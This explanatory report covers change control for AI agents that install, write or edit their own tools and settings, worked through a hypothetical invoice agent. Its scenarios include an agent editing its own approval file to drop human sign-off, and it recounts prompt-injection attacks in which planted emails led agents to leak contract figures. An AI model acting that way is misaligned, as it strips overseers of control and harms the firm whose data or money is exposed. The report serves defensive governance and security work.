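# Change control for AI agents that install, write or modify their own tools

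## How an AI agent comes to change its own tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions, memory, tools and permissions that let it act to carry out tasks. Before deploying one, an organisation usually checks what it can access, tests it and decides whether the risk is acceptable. This review covers the agent as it was at the time, but many agents can later install software, connect to new online services, save programs they wrote and edit their own settings. Any of these changes may leave the organisation running something that nobody has reviewed.

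Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before agents existed, and they developed change control, the practice of proposing, assessing, approving, testing, recording and, when necessary, reversing changes to a system. Applying it to agents means deciding which changes should send an agent back for review, who should decide, and how to enforce the decision.

### The parts of an agent

In an invented but ordinary case, a firm has an agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent has three tools, which let it read a mailbox, look up suppliers in a database and draft payments. A member of the finance staff releases each payment. The firm reviewed and approved the agent with those three tools.

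At the centre is the model, which takes in text and produces text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write the loop around it as

$$o_t \rightarrow r_t \rightarrow a_t \rightarrow o_{t+1}$$

where *o* is an observation, *r* the state of the model's reasoning and *a* an action. An email comes in (observation), the model works out that it is an invoice (reasoning) and asks for a supplier look-up (action), and the supplier's record is the next observation. Instructions from the firm tell the model what the job is. Memory holds notes that last from one task to the next.

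To open the mailbox, the model produces a request, and the harness carries it out. The harness is the software around the model that runs its loop, passes on its tool calls and enforces its permissions. A rule written in the instructions works only if the model follows it, but the harness can enforce a rule whatever the model produces, at least as long as the agent cannot alter the harness.

A tool is anything the agent can call to act or fetch information, such as a function, a program or an online service. A skill is a reusable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. For example, the supplier look-up is a tool, while a folder explaining how to handle a disputed invoice, including when to look up the supplier and when to stop and ask, is a skill. Zhou and colleagues model a skill as a triple *S* = (*M*, *R*, *C*), where *M* is the main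 instruction document, *R* is the supporting resources, such as templates or scripts, and *C* is the conditions for when to use the skill.

An agent's tools, memory and skills each need a different kind of control. According to *SoK*, a systematic review of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), organisations govern tools by granting permission for each one, and memory by restricting access to the store. For skills, they need to know where the skill came from, how far to trust it and whether it runs in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the machine. A firm that controls only a list of permitted tools can therefore miss a new skill, because the skill may work through tools already on the list.

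### Five routes by which the tools change

The most familiar route is installation, in which a person or the agent itself adds a software package, a skill or a plugin (an installable package that adds tools, skills or settings). In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a plugin is a directory of skills, subordinate agents, hooks and tool servers that the program installs and loads as one unit, according to Anthropic's documentation. Hooks "customize Claude Code's behavior at key points in its workflow" (Anthropic, *Customize Claude Code with plugins*), so a plugin can change how the harness behaves. Anthropic explains that recent versions list everything a plugin will install before the user accepts it, which helps when a person reads the list. Zhou and colleagues report more than 700,000 skills in the catalogue SkillsMP and more than 40,000 in ClawHub, and attackers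 have used such marketplaces to spread malicious skills.

An agent can gain tools by connecting to a server, without installing them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tool servers. The harness requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of accepted inputs. The model reads the descriptions and chooses which tools to use. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, calls this design "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call tools on its own judgement. The list may also depend on the credentials sent with the request, so a firm that gives its agent's login broader permissions can expand the toolset without adding a connection.

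A tool can also change on the server while keeping the name the firm approved. MCP allows a server's set of tools to change over time. The documentation for an official MCP programming kit, from Model Context Protocol, gives an example in which one line of code changes the description of a tool named "run-report" from "Run the weekly report" to "Run the weekly report and email it". An agent using the tool can then email the report as well as run it.

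Whether the firm hears of such a change depends on several conditions. The server must have declared that it sends change notices, and even then the specification only recommends sending them. Since the July 2026 revision, the client (the agent's side of the connection) must also have opted in to notices about tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026, changelog). The notice doesn't include what changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. The standard fields of a tool definition don't include a version number either. If the operator rewrites the code behind a tool but leaves its definition alone, the list stays the same, so there is no change to announce.

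MCP recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. This protects against a bad call, but less well against a bad change to a tool, because the person sees a familiar name and a plausible request and may have no reason to suspect that the tool behind the name has changed.

Agents also make their own tools. Zhou and colleagues find that the most heavily studied way for agents to acquire skills is to build them from their own past runs. A typical system keeps the successful runs, extracts a general procedure from them and packages it as a document or a piece of code to load next time. The standard example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It sets itself harder and harder tasks, and when it succeeds at a new one, the code that worked becomes a candidate for its library. Jiang and colleagues list Voyager's signal of success as self-verification, so the agent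 that wrote the code also judges whether it worked. A mistaken judgment does little harm in Minecraft, but an invoice agent that stored its own code in the same way would be running it against real accounts.

The remaining route is for the agent to edit its harness or settings. Permissions, hooks and lists of approved servers are often stored in ordinary files on the machine where the agent runs. If the agent has a tool for writing files and its account has write access to these files, it can change them like any others. Such an edit can remove the need for a person to approve an action, even if it adds no new tool.

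These routes overlap. One plugin can install a skill, add a hook and connect to a server, which can later change its tools.

### Change control in ordinary software

The most widely used statement of the classic procedure is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its configuration management controls are labelled CM. The current wording dates from 2020. NIST issued a minor release in August 2025, but its list of changes does not include the controls described here.

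Suppose the firm's developers want to move the invoice agent's supplier look-up to a new database. Under CM-2, the firm already has a baseline, which is a record of the reviewed and approved configuration that it compares later changes against. For this agent, the baseline would list the model version, the instructions, the three tools, the permissions and the actions that need a person's approval. NIST expects the organisation to update the baseline whenever someone installs or upgrades a component.

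CM-3 requires the firm to decide in advance which types of change to control. If adding a database is one of them, the developers must submit a proposal and justify it. CM-4 requires people with security or privacy duties to analyze the impact before the change goes live. They assess what the new database would expose and whether the existing safeguards would still work. A stricter version of CM-4 requires them to test the change in a separate environment, looking for "intentional malice" as well as flaws.

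Someone then approves or refuses the proposed change. NIST mentions committees called change advisory boards for this. CM-5 restricts access for making changes to qualified and authorised people. An optional addition requires two of them for changes to selected components, and NIST suggests rotating the pair to make collusion harder. Once the board approves a change, the developers test it before finalising it, then check that the safeguards it affected still work. The firm records the decision and the change, and keeps earlier baselines, including the configuration files, so that it can roll the system back to an earlier approved version.

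A separate NIST control, CM-11, covers software that users install themselves. It requires the organisation to set a policy, enforce it and monitor compliance. In NIST's examples, a policy might permit updates to existing software and downloads from an approved app store, and forbid programs "with unknown or suspect pedigrees". CM-7 offers a stricter option, an allow-list, which blocks any software not on it and can be as specific as individual scripts. For cloud services sold to the US government, FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* requires user-installed software to be monitored "Continuously".

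How many of the catalogue's requirements apply to a system depends on how much harm its failure could do. CSF Tools' *CM*, a website's digest of the catalogue, lists a baseline, an impact analysis, restrictions on who may make changes and a policy on user-installed software as requirements even for low-impact systems. Formal change approval under CM-3 is required only for systems of moderate impact or higher. Only high-impact systems need software that blocks a change until it is approved, according to the fuller entry in CSF Tools' *CM-3*. If an owner classified an invoice agent as low-impact, the agent could therefore satisfy the catalogue without a board ever reviewing its changes.

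NIST also leaves some decisions to the organisation, the largest being which types of change to control. Its catalogue gives a procedure for handling a controlled change to an agent, but the organisation has to decide whether saving a script or altering a tool description counts as one.

NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 controls for AI. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned uses. The page's name follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) places the agent volume last in the release order and schedules the series to finish in 2027. Most respondents to NIST's call for comments on agent security favour this approach. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings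 March 2026* (2026) names Amazon and Microsoft among many that want the existing controls extended and no new regime.

### Author, approver and system

Extending classic change control to agents is sensible, but agents break its assumption that the author of a change, the person who approves it and the system being changed are separate. In the classic case, a developer writes a new look-up, a board approves it, and the software stays the same until someone alters it.

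The assumption appears throughout the catalogue. CM-5 refers to qualified and authorised individuals. CM-9 includes an option to assign the configuration management process to staff "not directly involved in system development". NIST specifies that independent assessors do not assess their own work. CM-11 covers users who install software without asking, but it is written for employees, who are distinct from the software and answerable to their employer.

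Ordinary practice is looser than this. Small teams approve their own changes, and many programs update themselves overnight. But an automatic update normally carries out a decision made by someone at the vendor or in the IT department. When an agent writes a script during a task and saves it for next month, it has changed itself, and no one has approved the change unless somebody has built a checkpoint. When the agent edits the file that lists which actions need approval, it also changes the approver's powers. A remote tool poses a different problem, because its author works for another company and may never send the firm's board a proposal to consider.

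### Six changes to the invoice agent

Over some months the approved invoice agent goes through six changes.

| | Change | Route | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | It installs a library for reading PDF files | Installation | The agent, using outside developers' code |
| (b) | An approved tool server adds a "send" function | Change at the far end | The server's operator |
| (c) | It saves a reconciliation script that it wrote | Self-made tool | The agent |
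| (d) | It installs a third-party skill on handling overdue suppliers | Installation | The agent, using an outside author's text |
| (e) | It gains web browsing | Plugin, server or setting | The agent or a member of staff |
| (f) | It edits the file that lists which actions need approval | Settings | The agent |

The library in (a) helps with a job the firm has already approved, since many invoices arrive as PDFs. But it is also outside code that runs on the firm's machine and opens files from strangers. In (b), nobody at the firm did anything. The server remains on the approved list, but an agent that could only read and draft may now be able to send, and the word "send" doesn't specify what it can send or to whom.

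The script in (c) matches payments against invoices, using records the agent could already see. The agent could have done the same work line by line, but the script will run again every month and no person has read it. The skill in (d) might contain no code, only advice on which overdue suppliers to pay first and how to word the apology. A malware scan would find nothing in it, but the skill could still change where the money goes.

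Web browsing (e) lets the agent check a supplier's address. It also means the agent reads pages by unknown authors while it has access to the firm's mailbox, and it gives the agent a way to send information out. The edit in (f) may be a single line, but it removes the requirement that a person release every payment. It adds no tool, outside code or connection, and the three approved tools are unchanged since review.

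## What counts as a change in capability

None of the six changes alters the model inside the invoice agent, but most affect what the agent could do next week. To compare them, the firm has to separate what an agent can do today from what it could make itself able to do later. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues draw this distinction in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in November 2023 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

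### Contextual and reachable capability

The paper defines an AI system as a model together with its standing prompts and any databases that feed text into it. An affordance is a resource or opportunity the system has for affecting the world, such as internet access. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain, starting from its current ones.

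If a system knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual ones. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capability with a system like GPT-4 that cannot reliably add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator page and get the sum right, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability. Newer models are better at arithmetic, but the same reasoning applies to any task that a model does badly and a website does well.

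In symbols, let *B*(*A*) be the set of things the system could do with affordances *A*. Let *A*₀ be the affordances it has now, and *A*₁ those plus everything it could obtain. If an extra affordance never takes an ability away, then

$$B(A_0) \subseteq B(A_1) \subseteq \bigcup_A B(A)$$

with contextual capabilities on the left, reachable ones in the middle and absolute ones on the right. Installing a tool enlarges *A*₀. If the agent could already have installed that tool by itself, *A*₁ stays the same.

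A system with few affordances may still be able to gain more. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system that can interact with the world only by talking to researchers through a terminal. It might persuade them to give it internet access.

Capability is distinct from propensity, which is a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another when it could do either. For example, GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful content, but users who got round its refusals showed that it could.

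One of Sharkey and colleagues' main recommendations is to audit decisions that expand an AI system's affordances, including plugins, new interfaces, wider release and changes to guardrails. The audit should include a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. They suggest that an advanced agent should have to ask a person before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself. They also oppose giving AI systems "unfettered freedom to acquire new affordances", such as code libraries and software tools.

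They wrote this with catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems in mind and put safety ahead of cost. A full audit of every library would be excessive for an invoice agent, but they want the amount of auditing to rise with a system's capabilities and affordances, which allows a lighter check.

### The browser, the library and the skill

Web browsing, change (e), is the clearest case. The agent gains an affordance that immediately lets it do more, and the web then gives it access to other services, such as file converters and sign-up forms. Sharkey and colleagues would want an audit whether a staff member or the agent itself turned browsing on.

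The PDF library in (a) mostly makes the agent better at reading invoices, but it is still an affordance. If the library can also fetch linked files from the internet, and the firm's network allows the request, it gives the agent a new ability. The firm therefore needs to know which of the library's functions go beyond reading invoices and whether the agent's permissions would let them run.

The skill for overdue suppliers, (d), is harder to classify. It adds no permission or connection, so the list of the agent's affordances doesn't change. But text can change what a model can do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model with no hacking ability, which may acquire some when its standing prompt includes the documentation for hacking software. They recommend a renewed audit when a developer changes a system's reference databases, and say a new standing prompt may warrant one too.

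Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a philosophical reason to doubt that a prompt creates a capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, they propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They treat the prompt as a background condition, like the lighting when someone judges antique vases. Better light improves the judgments without making the person a better judge. By this account, the overdue-suppliers skill may improve the model's performance without changing its capabilities.

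The disagreement matters less here because Harding and Sharadin are describing a model, whereas the firm approved an agent, with its instructions and tools. Harding and Sharadin also suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test counts as part of what they are testing. The firm tested its agent with three tools and without the new skill. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about an agent with the skill than about the one it tested, whether or not we call the difference a capability.

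### How much a skill changes performance

The survey by Jiang and colleagues reports that skills curated by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Both figures come from an earlier version of SkillsBench, a set of tasks for measuring how much skills help.

The current version shows a wider gap. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance and office work. Each agent attempted each task three times with curated skills and three times without, and a program checked the results. The team rejected any skills that contained details of the solution, to keep them from giving away the answers. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, and the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points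 across combinations. On the nine finance and economics tasks, the pass rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3%.

Li and colleagues also calculate how much of the available room for improvement the skills used up:

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{skill}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}}$$

where each *p* is a pass rate. The average *g* was 25.5%, so curated skills closed about a quarter of the gap between the agents' unaided performance and a perfect score.

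In three of the combinations, agents wrote their own skills and then attempted the tasks with only those. They scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills. The logs showed that agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had written, that writing them took effort away from the task, and that some of the advice in them was wrong but stated confidently.

That was a hard test for self-written skills because, as *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agent wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment tasks, used a similar set-up and also found that self-written skills usually didn't help. But it notes that they might help if agents could keep, test and correct them over many tasks.

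A later experiment, *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), allowed some of this. An agent drafted a skill, tried it on tasks, studied the failures and revised it, producing up to four candidates. A separate reviewing agent rejected candidates that were unusable or made no real change. The team tested the resulting skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks, five times each, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate, all 83 tasks | Pass rate, 9 finance tasks |
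|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 28.9% |
| Written once by the agent | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Written, tested and revised by the agent | 60.7% | 26.7% |

An agent can now write better skills than people do, on average, when it can test them. On finance tasks, however, it did slightly worse with its revised skills than with no skills. That may be chance, as there were only nine such tasks, but an invoice agent's owner shouldn't assume that the overall result applies. The method also needs a program that can score each attempt. A firm could write one to check whether payments match invoices, but it would struggle to write one that scores decisions about how to treat an overdue supplier. Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing what these skills do before deploying them, because an agent may load them without a user's approval. Self-written tools can also contain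 security flaws.

Skills that help on average can still hurt on particular tasks or with particular agents. Even curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of Li and colleagues' 87 tasks, often because the skill prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the same skills on nine combinations of three models and three harnesses. On 37% of the tasks, a skill helped some combinations and hurt others. A marketplace's claim that a skill works is therefore weak evidence that it will help the firm's own agent, and a skill that helps today may hurt after the firm upgrades the model.

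Small edits may matter too. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a curated skill raised a small model's success rate on 40 tasks from 26.7% to 42.5%, but a rewritten version raised it only to 29.2%. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so this is only a hint that rewording can undo much of a skill's benefit.

Success rates can also miss a change altogether. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a comparison on 49 software tasks in which skills changed how agents behaved but barely changed the pass rate. One explanation comes from *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which sorted cases by what the skill contributed. The skill steadied the agent by giving it a procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases, and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. If the overdue-suppliers skill is typical, it will mostly change how the agent goes about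 its work.

### How text changes an agent's propensities

Measuring a propensity is different from measuring a capability, because more isn't always better. An invoice agent that is too cautious will send every invoice to a person, while one that is too bold will draft payments it should have questioned. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the chance of success on a task as

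$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here *θ* is the strength of the model's propensity, and *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ mark the range that suits the task. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, *a* sets its steepness, and *A* scales the peak to 1. The chance of success is high inside the range and falls on both sides.

They gave 12 models standing instructions that pushed them, in seven steps, towards one extreme or the other on four traits, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They then estimated *θ* from the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In 37 of the 48 model-trait pairings, the correlation between the push and the measured propensity was at least 0.9, so text alone can move a propensity a long way. But these instructions openly told the model which way to lean, and a skill about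 overdue suppliers would usually push less hard.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary skills that contained no bad instructions. They ran five models on three sets of tasks, covering online tools, computer use and household chores. They kept the tools, permissions and system prompt the same and varied only whether the agent received the text of up to three relevant skills. Each harmless request had a harmful counterpart, such as microwaving a mobile phone.

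Skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by the same amount. Skills written by experts added 8.7 points to the success rate and 12.7 to the unsafe rate. With skills, one model, Qwen3-30B, acted unsafely on 50 of the 151 harmful requests it had handled safely without them. It handled safely only 11 of the 165 on which it had previously acted unsafely.

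Both the content of the skills and the extra text they add affect how safely agents act. Agents acted unsafely on 53.4% of harmful requests when given skills that matched the task, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. When Zhang and colleagues had a model revise the skills over 100 rounds, using feedback only from harmless tasks, success on those tasks rose by 9.6 points, but the unsafe rate rose by another 4.9 points.

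Some of this increase is probably capability, since an agent that knows the steps will get further with a harmful request. The phone example looks more like propensity, because the agent was already able to put the phone in the microwave and turn it on. It refused without skills, but did it with them, even though it had recognised the danger.

These results come from fairly small models, and stronger ones may refuse more consistently. The unsafe rate also applies only to harmful requests, which an invoice agent should seldom receive, but it will receive some. An email from a fraudster posing as an unpaid supplier would prompt the agent to load a skill about overdue suppliers, and a reviewer who compared the agent's permissions before and after it loaded the skill would find no difference.

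### Whether a review should cover everything within reach

Suppose the firm lets its agent install whatever it likes from a public marketplace. There is then an argument that none of the agent's installations should trigger a new review:

1. A review should cover everything the agent can come to do without further approval.
2. An agent that is free to install tools can come to do whatever those tools allow.
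3. So the review should cover everything the agent can reach by installing tools, and an installation within that set is nothing new.

The argument for the first premise is that approval is the last point at which someone with the authority to refuse has to look at the agent. If the review didn't consider something the agent can later do without asking, nobody did. One objection is that we don't vet employees for everything they could conceivably do, but a manager can ask what an employee is doing, and an employee has a job to lose. The premise also doesn't require equal attention to every possibility, so a reviewer can spend just a minute on a remote one.

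The premise covers only what the agent can reach without anyone's consent. This is slightly narrower than Sharkey and colleagues' reachable capabilities, which include anything the agent could get by persuading someone to grant it. An agent that talks a manager into turning on web browsing has obtained an approval, even if the manager was wrong to give it, so the premise doesn't cover that case.

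The second premise is too strong, because an agent may fail to find a tool or to use it well. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to about 34,000 real skills and tested them on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2% of the tasks when it was given the right skills, and 40.1% when it had to search the collection for them. When the collection didn't include the purpose-made skills, it passed 38.4%, only three points more than with no skills, and two other models did slightly worse than with none.

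An agent may thus be able to do much less in practice than its permissions suggest. But Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, and a firm that relies on its agent being bad at searching loses that protection when it upgrades. It's safer for a review to assume that the agent can find and use whatever it is allowed to install.

With that assumption, the argument holds. If the firm reviewed only three tools, its review was already inadequate before the agent installed anything. But there are three objections to reviewing the whole reachable set.

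Nobody can list everything an agent could do. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 public skills, including some duplicates between sources. Even a complete list of skills would leave out much of what an agent could do by combining them, and tools that are safe alone may be unsafe together.

The set of available tools also keeps changing as other people publish new ones. Li and colleagues' count of skills rose from about 37,000 in January 2026 to more than two million by the end of April, with 33,692 additions dated to a single day. A firm that approved "anything in the public catalogues" in January had therefore approved, by May, a collection more than fifty times as large, including skills that no reviewer could have assessed because nobody had written them yet.

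The remaining objection is to the words "nothing new", because an installation may leave the reachable set unchanged and still change what the agent can do today, how well it does it and what it tends to do. For example, the agent could have paid suppliers in a strange order before it installed the overdue-suppliers skill, but afterwards it may do so every week. Risk depends on how likely an action is as well as whether it is possible, and the experiments with skills show that installing one can change that likelihood considerably.

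### Approving a limit

The firm can avoid listing everything by limiting what the agent can reach and reviewing those limits. It might let the agent install software only from an internal store of versions that staff have checked, let it connect only to the firm's mail server and supplier database, and bar it from sending payments itself. The reviewer approves or rejects the limits based on the worst outcome possible if the agent used everything within them. Once the limits are approved, only changes that would widen them need new approval, so the agent can install any software they allow.

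This deals with the first objection, because a reviewer can judge a rule such as "no outgoing connections except these two" without knowing every program that might run under it. It deals with the second as long as outsiders can't add to the store or alter what is in it. A limit that only named a public marketplace would not deal with the second objection, since strangers would decide what the marketplace contained.

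The harness or the network must enforce the limit. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes one way to do this for skills. Each skill comes with a manifest declaring the permissions it needs, and the framework checks sensitive actions against those permissions while the skill runs. A skill for formatting invoices would fail if it tried to open a network connection it hadn't declared.

Under these limits, the PDF library (a) can be installed without a new review if it comes from the store. Web browsing (e) needs a review because it opens network access. The skill for overdue suppliers (d) could pass every check on sources, permissions and connections, because giving advice requires no permission.

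The third objection is therefore partly right. A limit caps the harm an agent can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from becoming more likely to do harm within the cap. The member of staff who releases payments might notice that they are in an odd order, or see familiar names and approve the list.

Zhang and colleagues reduced unsafe behaviour by adding a checker that examined each proposed action in light of the request and blocked those it judged unsafe. With skills loaded, Qwen3-30B's unsafe rate fell from 86.7% to 44.0% on household tasks, from 66.2% to 20.0% on computer use and from 30.7% to 6.9% on online tools. These are large reductions, but many unsafe actions remained in household tasks and computer use. The checker also lowered success on harmless tasks by between 2.7 and 7.7 points.

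If the text guides decisions about money, the firm should also test the agent before and after the change. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a study of failures that skills cause, recommends treating the loading of a skill as a configuration decision, with paired tests of correctness and cost. The invoice agent's owner could take fifty past cases of overdue payments to suppliers, add a few fraudulent demands, and run the agent on all the cases with and without the skill. If the payments it drafts differ, someone in finance should decide whether the new ones are better before the skill goes live.

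## Tools that are safe alone and unsafe together

Testing the agent with and without one new skill checks a single change. But an agent uses its tools together, and two tools that each pass review can do harm in combination. For example, reading and sending email are both ordinary functions, but an agent that does both can read a stranger's message asking for the firm's supplier list and reply with the list attached.

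An agent can leak private data when one tool brings in text from someone the firm has no reason to trust, another reads private data, and a third sends data out. None of the tools has to be malicious or faulty, because the agent connects them by reading the output of one and writing the input for the next. A harness that checks permissions one call at a time will allow every step.

### Two rules for sets of tools

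Outside text, such as an email, is dangerous because a model may follow instructions in it as though they came from the user. Simon Willison, the software developer who named this attack prompt injection, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid that combination entirely.

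One tool can have several of these properties. A mailbox holds private data, and anyone can put text into it by sending an email. Willison describes an MCP server from the code-hosting site GitHub that had all three, because it could read public comments and private code, and publish changes. Ways to send data out are also easy to overlook. An agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or by giving the user a link to click.

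Filtering out the malicious instructions would be less restrictive, but it has a poor record. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison reports that a team attacked 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An email that persuades an agent to pay a false invoice does its damage without any data leaving the firm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening the last property. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these:

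- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state (for example, by altering a record or making a payment) or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval. Meta lets an agent switch from one pair to another during a session if the switch breaks the path from A through B to C. For example, the agent could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

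Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected that it treats A and C together as safe, though the pair can do harm without any private data. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can reply to them could send fraudulent messages in the firm's name. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that a person may approve a warning without reading it.

### The invoice agent gains an outlet

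The firm approved its invoice agent with two of the three properties. Several of the later changes add the missing one.

| Invoice agent | A: untrusted input | B: private data | C: acts or communicates unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | Emails | Mailbox, supplier records | No, a person releases payments |
| After (b), new "send" function | Emails | Mailbox, supplier records | Yes, if "send" reaches outsiders |
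| After (e), web browsing | Emails, web pages | Mailbox, supplier records | Yes, through the addresses it requests |
| After (f), edited approval list | Emails | Mailbox, supplier records | Yes, it can release payments |

A reviewer who looked only at the "send" function would see a feature that thousands of programs have. It is dangerous here because the agent also has access to the mailbox and the supplier records, which the firm approved months earlier. If the agent could already send messages and look up suppliers, the mailbox would have been the dangerous addition.

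The two rules differ on the change in (f). Willison's rule concerns stolen data, so it doesn't clearly apply to an agent that starts releasing payments by itself. Meta's rule does apply, because the agent can now change state without supervision.

Even the approved agent may have had a limited way to send data out. If it can put a link in the notes on a draft payment, an employee who clicks the link will send any data contained in the address to an outside server.

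### The number of combinations

With three tools, the firm had three pairs and one triple to consider. In general, *n* tools make

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \text{ pairs} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{n}{3} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} \text{ triples}$$

so 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A 21st tool adds 20 pairs and 190 triples. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need 35 hours to approve that one tool. Changing an existing tool costs nearly as much. If one of the 20 gains a function, as in (b), the reviewer has to reconsider 19 pairs and 171 triples. Some agents also add, merge and delete skills as they work, and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveys 124 papers on skill libraries that change in this way.

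Small risks add up over this many combinations. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, write the risk of a path as *r* = *aq*, where *a* is the chance that the agent follows the path and *q* the chance that following it ends in harm. For *N* paths with an average risk of *r*, they approximate the chance that at least one leads to harm as

$$R = 1 - (1 - r)^N$$

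If each of the 190 pairs had a one-in-a-thousand risk, *R* would be about 17%. The formula gives only a rough idea of the growth because it treats the risks as independent, and real failures seldom are.

### How many combinations are dangerous

Labelling each tool and matching the labels is one way to avoid checking every combination. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to audit the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The agents labelled each skill by what its output might contain, such as passwords or text from strangers, and by what it did with its input, such as running it as a command. Nine rules specified which output labels are dangerous in combination with which input labels. For example, a skill that outputs private data is a risk when combined with one that sends its input over the network.

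Only 9.9% of the skills passed without any findings, and 30.4% received a conditional verdict, meaning a person may need to review them. Guo and colleagues connected any two skills that shared a type of risk, which produced 75,373 connections among the 499 skills with at least one risk of the kinds in the nine rules. This number exaggerates the danger, because they didn't show that one connected skill could pass anything to the other. The verdicts also depended on the model doing the audit. When eight models each audited the 20 most popular skills, the share given a conditional verdict ranged from 5% to 45%.

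In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how many such connections an attacker could use. When they matched labels in SkillProbe's style, they found 829,462 connections among 1,062 popular skills. They attacked a random 500 of these on each of three harnesses, and 16.5% of the tests succeeded. Their program, KnotScryer, connects two skills only if the agent can see the first one's output and supply the second one's input. It found 13 dangerous chains among the same 1,062 skills, and all 13 worked on at least one harness.

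They then ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, and it found 612 chains. To test the chains, they planted instructions in content that each chain's first skill would read and gave the agent a general task. Across nine combinations of model and harness, the attack worked on 79.2% of the chains on average.

One of their cases closely resembles the invoice agent after (b). An agent had one skill for reading an Outlook inbox and another for sending email. The inbox contained a phishing email and a message from the chief financial officer listing contract amounts. When the user asked the agent to check the emails and "handle what's needed", it sent the contract amounts to the attacker.

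The attacker had an advantage because the phishing email named the sending skill, which an outsider would have to know or guess. Reviewing skills one at a time also had some value, since a Cisco scanner flagged at least one skill in 522 of the 612 chains, although it couldn't identify the chain. The scanner rated every skill safe in 84 chains, and these are the clearest evidence that approving each skill doesn't amount to approving the set.

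Most combinations are probably harmless. Wang, Qian and colleagues (*When Safe Skills Collide*, 2026) used software to check all 211,575 pairs of 651 skills that were safe alone under their policy. It looked for forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and connecting to the network, and flagged 22.25% of the pairs. A person then audited 200 of the flagged pairs, and the results imply that only about 18% of all the flagged pairs were real risks. From this, and with some further assumptions, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. At that rate, 20 such skills chosen at random would include about eight risky pairs.

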